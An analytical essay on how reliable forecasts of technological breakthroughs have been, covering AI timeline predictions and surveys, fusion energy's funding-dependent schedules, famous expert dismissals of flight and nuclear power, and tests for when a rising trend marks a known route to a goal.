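Armstrong and Sotala tried to measure the record with a database of 257 published predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year each. The dates often disagreed by fifty years. They also tended to fall 16 to 25 years after the prediction, both for people labelled experts (21 of 62) and for those labelled non-experts (13 of 33). Because the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise showed no sign of helping. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

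The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) contained an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the database had no column showing who was an expert. One of its eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, "expert authority", applied to exactly 62 of the 95 predictions. This label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An expert who gave an argument or a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

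Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them, and Grace published the result:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The claim that experts and laypeople make the same predictions no longer holds. But the correction doesn't show that experts are more accurate. The people working on AGI may be the most optimistic because they know the most about it, or because only optimists choose to work on it.

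Several of the original findings still hold. Two predictions fifty years apart can't both be nearly right, so many of the dates must be badly wrong. Most groups still favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The data offer little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed.

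Armstrong and Sotala found it suspicious that these 15 looked so much like the newer ones, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. A 1965 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040 can't have failed yet, so a list of failed predictions will contain mostly short-range ones, whatever the forecasters were thinking. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

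### Did fusion's dates assume money that never came?

According to an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 with estimates of how far off it was. They fitted a curve to these estimates and report that the first electricity from fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years before the paper, 28.3 twenty years before, 27.8 ten years before and 17.8 at the time of writing. The expected year therefore slipped from about 2012 to 2031 and then to 2041, where it stayed for the last decade.

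That would be encouraging, but the data are poor. At least ten of the 45 entries are versions of the joke, which Takeda and colleagues counted as sincere estimates because, they argue, scientists choose what to repeat. A straight line fitted to the data also shows the wait getting shorter, but a slope that small could easily be due to chance. Takeda also co-founded a fusion company.

A better way to judge fusion's promises is to read one. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* for reaching a demonstration reactor, which would show that fusion could supply electricity commercially. The plan gave five schedules, called "Logics", because the planners did not know how much money they would get.

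| Schedule | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with progress limited by funds | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Aggressive, with ample but limited funds | Late 1990s |
| Logic IV | Accelerated, with funding a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met immediately | Around 1990 |

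The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail and gave 1998 as its target. In 1978 dollars, it required $794 million for the financial year 1986, and the slower Logic II required $506 million. The actual budget that year was $361.5 million, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). That was about $220 million in 1978 dollars, a little over a quarter of what Logic III required and less than half of what Logic II required. The plan's forecast for spending that low was close to "possibly never".

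By then Congress had made the date a national goal. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1980) called for a large engineering device running by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Stephen Dean, who had chaired the 1976 planning committee, describes the law in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* as calling for a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort. Later budgets fell far short of that amount.

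The same thing happened with the next date. In the early 1990s the Department of Energy adopted the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2025, though it admitted it could not fund even a minimum version of the programme its advisers had recommended. A review panel found the 2025 goal reasonable if the necessary funds were available, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The department's plan then called for $366 million in 1996, rising to $860 million a year, but the budget for 2000 was $250 million, according to AIP (1999). No demonstration plant was running in 2025.

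Many of fusion's missed dates were conditional. The planners of 1976 said what they could do with a certain amount of money, though people who quote their date usually leave out that condition. The planners didn't get the money, so their claim was left untested rather than shown to be false.

But lack of money doesn't explain everything. The GAO, the US government's auditor, warned in 1979 that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems, and that some "formidable" ones remained in physics and engineering. Physics Today reported in November 1980 that the Department of Energy itself had opposed an earlier version of the 1980 law as unrealistically ambitious. ERDA had also allowed for disappointing results, and in its pessimistic version of Logic III the reactor started up in 2005.

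Government funding has not kept ITER, a huge experimental reactor in France, on schedule. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed in 2006 to build it and expected to start it in about 2016. They have kept paying for it, but in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. Some of the delay came from faulty parts and poor coordination, and we can learn little about the physics from those problems. Even so, ITER makes it hard to believe that money alone would have produced a working power plant in 1998.

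Fusion researchers still disagree about what held them back. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (May 2026), Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, blamed inadequate funding. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory pointed to the need for materials that can survive extreme heat and radiation, and Takeda to the difficulty of making all the parts of a plant work together. If Gleason or Takeda is right, more money in the 1980s would have exposed these problems earlier, but nobody knows how long solving them would have taken.

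### Why researchers overpromise

Researchers compete for money, and the people who award it often can't check a forecast. Suppose one group honestly says its machine will take thirty years and a rival promises the same machine in ten. The rival is likely to get the grant, so other groups learn to promise ten years as well. In a 1982 magazine interview that Muehlhauser found, Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory, said that AI researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. Armstrong and Sotala describe a popular explanation for dates about twenty years ahead, which is that such dates are close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during the forecaster's present career.

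Forecasts can also be too optimistic even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose a technology will really take 40 years, and ten researchers make honest estimates that are right on average but typically miss by about ten years. The shortest estimate will be about 25 years on average. If journalists and investors pay most attention to that one, they will hear a sincere forecast that is about 15 years too short.

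AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated the size of such selection effects for AI. People who are optimistic about a field are more likely to become experts in it, and AI Impacts guessed that this makes the median prediction around two decades too early. Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published, which it thought might make the dates in public statements earlier by less than a decade. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that an anonymous survey is more trustworthy than a collection of public statements, and that a survey of a whole discipline is more trustworthy than a survey of the people working on its most ambitious goal.

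Promises also create obligations, a central idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about future technology affect what people do now. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente called the process a promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise a result to attract support, and officials and companies who accept the promise build it into their plans. The promise then becomes a requirement for the researchers. If they fall behind, they could lose the programme by admitting it, so they make a new and more detailed promise.

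Something similar happened in fusion. ERDA's planners gave dates that depended on funding, and Nuclear News (2002) describes the 1980 law as writing their plan into statute. Fusion then had an official date, but its funding still depended on a yearly vote. Officials who wanted the programme to continue had good reason to keep quoting the date.

The cycle can also help promises come true. Chip companies treated Moore's law as a timetable, and their suppliers developed new machines to fit it, which helped keep the trend going. This worked because engineers could see roughly what to do next and a shared deadline helped them coordinate, but a deadline helps much less when progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

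### How much should a bad record count?

Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a breakthrough is near, and then researchers announce that one is. The likelihood ratio of that announcement depends on who makes it, as these invented figures show.

| | Researchers who often overpromise | Cautious researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an announcement if success is near | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of an announcement if it is not | 60% | 5% |
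| Likelihood ratio of an announcement | 1.5 | 12 |
| Chance that success is near, after an announcement | 7% | 39% |
| Chance that success is near, after silence | 1.3% | 2.2% |

We start with odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. An announcement from the overpromisers raises these to 1.5 to 19, or about 7%, while one from the cautious researchers raises them to 12 to 19, or about 39%. The overpromisers' announcement is almost worthless, but it is still slight evidence of success. A sceptic who responds by lowering the estimate below 5% has made a mistake, because a bad record is a reason to ignore an announcement, which would leave the estimate at 5%.

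Silence from people who normally boast is more informative. If they say nothing, our estimate should fall from 5% to 1.3%, because they would almost certainly have spoken up if they had anything to show.

An announcement is evidence of failure only if researchers are less likely to make one when success is near, which can happen when they have a reason for secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. But people who depend on public funding or investors rarely have a reason to hide good news for long.

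We can use a record of broken promises to estimate only the 60% in the table, the chance of an announcement when success is not near. If researchers have never succeeded, nobody knows how they talk when they are about to. Even for the 60%, we also have to count the times when they made no promise. AI's founders made bold claims for about fifteen years, but most of their successors then kept quiet for two decades, so the rate of false alarms is lower than a list of famous quotations suggests.

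The number of broken promises also matters less than people think. Until somebody reaches a goal, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, even on the day before the breakthrough. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database all failed because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Anyone who has already lowered their estimate because the search has been long and unsuccessful should not lower it again by the same amount for the broken promises. The promises do add some evidence, because they show that the people closest to the work underestimated its difficulty.

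A date that keeps moving does not prove that the forecasting was bad. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that a reactor was said to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty when they were twenty, and thirty when they were thirty. He offered this as an update of the old joke, but the forecasts almost exactly match Laplace's rule, which gives even odds that a search that has failed so far will succeed within about as long again. An honest forecaster who knew only the age of the programmes would have given much the same dates.

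But that forecaster would also have admitted to being very unsure. After 30 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 24% chance of success within the next ten years and a 10% chance that success will take more than 279 years. With a range this wide, promising a breakthrough for a particular year is overconfident, even if that year is a sensible guess.

### A forecast that was wrong but not by much

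In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months.

He said "the code" without specifying a company, and the natural meaning is most of the code that programmers everywhere produce. By that standard he was clearly wrong. Google, which employs tens of thousands of programmers, said in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code, and many companies used AI far less.

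That same month Amodei said that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. This claim is narrower than his March prediction, and even for Anthropic it seems to have been generous. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, a spokesperson told Fortune that AI was writing between 70% and 90% of the company's code, so the firm most likely to fit the forecast had reached it only at the top of its own range. The prediction about essentially all code can't be scored because Amodei said only that it might happen.

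If we record only hits and misses, this forecast looks the same as Minsky's from 1967, even though Minsky was wrong by decades and Amodei, at least about his own company, by months. A listener in March 2025 who dismissed the forecast as typical AI hype, and expected programmers to keep writing nearly all their code by hand, would have been further from the truth than Amodei was. A more useful record would also include how late each result came and how far it fell short.

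However, scoring by substance makes it easy to excuse a failed forecast. The speaker can choose a narrower meaning once the results are in, as Amodei did, and a critic can choose a broader one. The share of code written by AI is also an ambiguous measure, because AI may write most of the lines while people still do much of the work of deciding what the program should do and checking that it does. The fairest method is to decide what the words mean when the forecast is made. Someone who had decided in March 2025 that "the code" meant Anthropic's own would now score the prediction as roughly right but late, while someone who had taken it to mean everybody's would score it as a clear miss.

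## How good are experts at ruling breakthroughs out?

Sceptics make forecasts too, but their record is harder to collect because people soon forget the correct ones. A scientist's remark that a machine is decades away becomes famous if the machine arrives two years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, used several such remarks in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that experts often can't see that a breakthrough is close. Toby Ord drew on the same cases in his book *The Precipice* (2020), but concluded only that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we should become more sceptical of the technology without betting our lives on their being right, because their record isn't good enough for that.

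### Three famous dismissals

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next morning. By Ord's account, he then thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more than one new neutron, so the process sustains itself. Ord notes that there is some debate about the exact timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved.

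In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". In December 1942 he led the team that produced one in the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago.

In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903.

Few people were better placed to judge than these three, and two of them later built what they had doubted. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "fifty years away" often means only "I don't see how to do it". A researcher can have the same feeling fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it.

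If he is right, an expert's sense that a goal is far off is weak evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of experts would call a breakthrough distant when it really is, and that 80% would still call it distant when it is five years away. A dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and should lower a 10% estimate that the breakthrough is five years away to about 8.6%. A second expert's dismissal for the same reason should lower it by even less. But a dismissal isn't evidence that the breakthrough is near, because, as Yudkowsky points out, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

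### Why there may be no agreed warning

Yudkowsky's title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students with company glanced at the others, saw that they looked calm and usually stayed seated. When three students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five groups out of eight, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

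According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. But people can leave when the alarm rings without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will do the same for AI. He expects there to be earlier signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

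One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, whereas most experts judge by what they know themselves. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, a physicist outside the project could have believed that nuclear power was fifty years away. Another reason is that researchers judge difficulty by how hard their work is with today's tools. He estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier.

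Milestones are also ambiguous. Some people had expected a computer to need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess doesn't require it.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that the reader has to interpret, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best programs were then right 50% to 60% of the time, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach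 80% to 90%. Within months, one program had reached about 70%. By the end of 2019, researchers had reported about 90%, so the forecast seems to have been only narrowly correct.

This is only an anecdote, but the question is a good one, because anyone who knows enough to rule out AGI for thirty years should be able to rule out many lesser advances for two years.

Yudkowsky's own predictions have had mixed results so far. He imagined that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now can, and experts disagree about AGI as much as ever, which fits his view that people can argue about any sign. But he also suggested that it would become socially acceptable to call AGI ten years away only when AGI was very close. The heads of AI companies now do so routinely, so either AGI is very close or that guess was wrong,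 though he described the scenario it came from as implausibly specific.

### Checking the cases

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird (2020) agreed with much of what Yudkowsky and Ord concluded but thought their examples were weaker than they looked. Much of his case comes from Ord's own footnotes.

Rutherford's confident pessimism annoyed Szilard and sent him looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the timing of his idea is less astonishing than "the very next morning" suggests. Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford saw the potential for a weapon and was deliberately hiding it. If so, he misled the public rather than misjudging the physics.

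Rutherford's reasoning was also better than his conclusion. The experiments he was discussing fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released, because most of the particles missed. That was a real limit on one method, like the limit that defeated the alchemists, but he wrongly applied it to every method, including ones nobody had thought of.

Fermi may not have made a mistake. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by "remote possibility", Fermi answered, "ten percent". Rabi objected that ten percent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% do sometimes happen, so we would have to see many more of Fermi's forecasts to know whether this one was a mistake. Yudkowsky describes the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is equivalent but sounds much more like a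 blunder.

The evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave seven years later. As Aird points out, he may have invented or embellished it, since the story made the achievement more impressive. Or he may have said it once in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he meant it, he said it privately to his brother, so it tells us little about what experts say in public.

Some dismissals of flight are better documented. In a signed 1901 article in *McClure's Magazine*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that a flying machine able to carry even one man wherever he liked would require "some new metal or some new force". Readers could check this reason, and the Wrights went on to fly without a new metal or a new force.

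Several readers of Aird's post defended the original argument. One replied that the Rutherford case becomes stronger if his remark provoked the discovery, because he could hardly have foreseen that. If confident dismissals regularly provoke somebody into proving them wrong, experts are even less reliable than Ord and Yudkowsky claimed. Aird accepted part of this, though he doubted that it happens often. (Yudkowsky tells a similar story about his panel. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room, so the panellists knew that he might have his researchers attempt whatever they named.)

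Another reader argued that it makes little practical difference whether Fermi's estimate was reasonable. A person who hears "remote possibility" will probably imagine something much less likely than 10%, and will prepare accordingly. If experts tend to call a 10% chance remote, the public can't learn from them whether a breakthrough is close. Aird replied that listeners can at least ask for a number, as Rabi did. That would solve the problem only if experts were willing to answer and their numbers were good. Bad numbers could make things worse, because a precise figure sounds more reliable than a vague phrase.

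Aird's objection to how Yudkowsky and Ord found their cases is more serious, because it would apply even if all three were clear mistakes. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. They made ten mistakes if they were right 99% of the time, and 990 if they were right 1% of the time. Somebody looking for three mistakes would find them in either case, so the examples have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't help us judge which rate is closer to the truth. Three dismissals chosen at random would be far more informative, because the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million if experts were right 99% of the time, and 97% if they were right 1% of the time.

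One of Aird's readers partly answered this. Flight and nuclear energy would probably appear on any list of the hundred most important technologies. If both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of the most important technologies did, however the examples were chosen. This lower limit is useful to somebody worried about AGI. It supports Ord's advice not to bet our lives on a dismissal, but not the stronger claim that experts very often fail to see a breakthrough coming a few years ahead.

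### Why old forecasts are hard to score

To find out how often experts are wrong, we need forecasts that weren't chosen because they were wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study of them. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Some forecasts were clear enough to check. One from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when it was actually about 370. Many others were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that might fit a chess computer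 or might fit no machine built by then.

Even the clear forecasts rarely came with probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is an excellent record for a forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance, but a terrible one for a forecaster who gave each 90%. Muehlhauser also found that studies usually had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend or a poll of educated people from the same year, so nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been difficult. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had a definite plan to check their answers.

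The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics and scoring their probabilities. People often cite his work for the claim that expert forecasts become no better than chance after about five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined toward chance, but by less than he had expected from the claim. Few of the questions resembled "will somebody discover how to do this?", so Tetlock's results are only indirect evidence about breakthroughs.

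### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

One old list does allow a rough score. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that in 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

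The experts gave high marks to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave the lowest marks to the forecasts of human hibernation and of digging with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Their separate list of "less likely" innovations also implies high confidence, even if that statement is read more modestly. They gave the items on that list odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability of at most 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. They should have expected at least 83 successes from the main list, and there were about 45.

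Every dated forecast also tests the sceptics who would have rejected it. A sceptic who had rejected everything on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right about 55 times out of 100. That is better than Kahn and Wiener did, but a sceptic who had been 90% sure of each rejection would have been badly overconfident too.

More radical breakthroughs are easier to rule out correctly. Kahn and Wiener listed ten radical possibilities, including antigravity and interstellar travel, and wrote that they did not expect any of them by 2000, or perhaps ever. Those predictions seem to have held up.

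Popular futurists' predictions have also been easy to reject correctly. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but a stricter grader who took the same predictions as written gave him about 7%. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The same person graded the other well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list. Several had been too vague to score, and the best of the rest was right about 10% of the time. A more generous grader would have given higher marks, but by this one person's grading, someone who denied everything these futurists predicted would have been right about nine times out of ten without knowing anything about technology. A sceptic's success rate therefore depends heavily on whose claims they reject.

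### Two surveys of AI researchers

The data on AI forecasts are better because researchers have asked large groups the same precise questions more than once. In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. She asked them when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay.

Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late, as we'd expect from unbiased forecasters. The researchers had predicted the history essay for 2023, the same year Alexander assigned to it. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence interval. They had been very sure that AI would have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

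Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, achieved five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The panel even predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019.

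The count of nine to none exaggerates the bias. The earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could have been late yet. A fair count is possible only after the dates have passed. But the timing doesn't explain the eight misses outside the confidence intervals, or the poker forecast.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Many researchers may simply choose a number of years that sounds right for "hard but not impossible" and repeat it whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates should have stayed the same if they depended only on the milestones, or moved six years later if everyone was repeating the same number of years. The median date moved three years later. Wording also affected the answers. In 2016, two descriptions of human-level AI that meant nearly the same thing produced median waits of 45 and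 122 years.

One later result makes both panels look too cautious. The 2016 researchers' median date for AI to prove new theorems that a top mathematics journal might publish was 2066, and the 2022 researchers' was 2037. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 arguably meets that standard, 40 years before the first date and 11 before the second. It was also a breakthrough in the sense used here, not just more of what already worked.

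### Do forecasting specialists do better?

Perhaps AI researchers know too little about forecasting. Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament with prize money from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had been settled by June 2023.

Entrants spread their probability over a range of possible answers, and the scoring rule rewarded them for putting a lot of it near the true one. Treating every answer in the range as equally likely would score zero. Metaculus's combined forecast averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all its questions of this type, and beat zero on about 70% of them. The forecasters knew something about AI, though not much. The questions may also have been unusually hard.

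Prieto then checked where the true answers fell within the forecast ranges and found no overall bias toward faster or slower progress. But the forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their overestimates were often far too high.

These overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem. The computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that people mostly use for scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on when conference deadlines fall.

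The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later compared subject experts with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting world events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups expected much lower scores than language models achieved on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

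A possible reason is that superforecasters rely on the outside view, which leads them to expect slow change because that is what usually happens. This works well for elections and wars, but badly when a quantity starts to grow faster than it has before.

### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Experts continued to underestimate AI progress after ChatGPT. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had since scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030, and concluded that the median expert was substantially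 underestimating progress.

FRI added that the organisers of the test keep changing its problems, so later models may score below 33% on newer sets. A reader pointed out that the set was also small, with only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% was therefore equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four best models had each solved just one, though between them they had solved three different problems.

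Luck could explain part of that. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and several companies had models that could have done so by chance. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

We might expect AI enthusiasts to make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

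| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
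| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Two of the starting values changed because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open.)

The survey respondents did well on the whole, and their errors went in both directions. They most clearly underestimated progress on cybersecurity and growth in revenue. Some of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. The companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of the respondents who explained their reasoning seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point.

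The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times the actual figure, and progress on fixing software bugs. Flaws in the test, SWE-bench Verified, may partly explain the second error. In February 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had published an audit of 138 of the test's problems that models often failed. At least 59% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A score near 88% may therefore have been harder to reach than the respondents had reason to think.

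None of these tests closely matches the task of ruling out a breakthrough. Scores on most of them were already rising, so a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing whether anybody would have a new idea. If people do badly at this easier task, we have little reason to trust them when they say something is impossible for decades, but people who do well at it may still be wrong about breakthroughs. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Both groups had been watching the same tests, and a year of results was not enough to show which group forecast better.

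## When does recent progress amount to a known route?

A forecaster who extends a rising test score to AGI has to show that progress on the test leads there.

### Early success on the wrong path

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Their program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

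Adding more words and rules to translation programs wasn't enough, because a translator often has to know about the world as well as the language. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his toy box. Readers know the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, which they didn't learn from a dictionary or a grammar book.

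The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onward, took the idea of the "first-step fallacy" from Bar-Hillel. This is the mistake of assuming that an early success lies on a path to the goal, and that more steps of the same kind will reach it. Dreyfus pointed out that someone who has climbed a hill has no reason to expect to reach the sky by carrying on.

He was right that the inference is invalid, but he also argued that nobody could claim to be making progress toward AI, because nobody knew that AI was possible. That goes too far, because an early success is still some evidence that the approach is right. It is weak evidence when wrong approaches also tend to start well, as they do if the researchers choose which sentences to translate.

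Bar-Hillel made the opposite mistake. He considered giving a machine the general knowledge that his example requires, and dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". Today's language models interpret his sentence easily, having picked up that knowledge from huge amounts of text. Good translation came from a different approach than the one taken in 1954.

### Four tests for a trend

The Wright Flier and the Bell Rocket Belt both started with very short flights, but only the Flier could be greatly improved. In October 1905, less than two years after their first flight, the Wrights flew about 39 km around a field in Ohio, which is farther than Blériot flew to cross the Channel. Evans concludes that a forecaster needs a theory of why a machine will get better or why it won't. We can turn this into four tests for treating a trend as a known route:

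- The measured quantity tracks the goal, so a machine can't score well and still be far from it.
- The forecaster can state the remaining gap in the same units as the trend.
- There is a reason for the trend to continue until it closes the gap.
- No component is still to be invented.

A plan in 1905 to fly across the Channel could have passed all four tests. Distance flown was the right quantity to measure, the distance still needed was known, and better engines and more practice would allow longer flights without any new principle. The Rocket Belt's designers could also measure their progress in seconds of flight and state how many more they needed, but the weight of the fuel gave them reason to expect the trend to stop. Maxim's steam-powered aircraft lacked a necessary component, a light enough engine.

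A known route can still be slow. Evans notes that people could have predicted from Moore's law that pocket computers would become useful. But Apple released its Newton handheld computer too early, in the 1990s, and would have done better to work on something else for twenty years.

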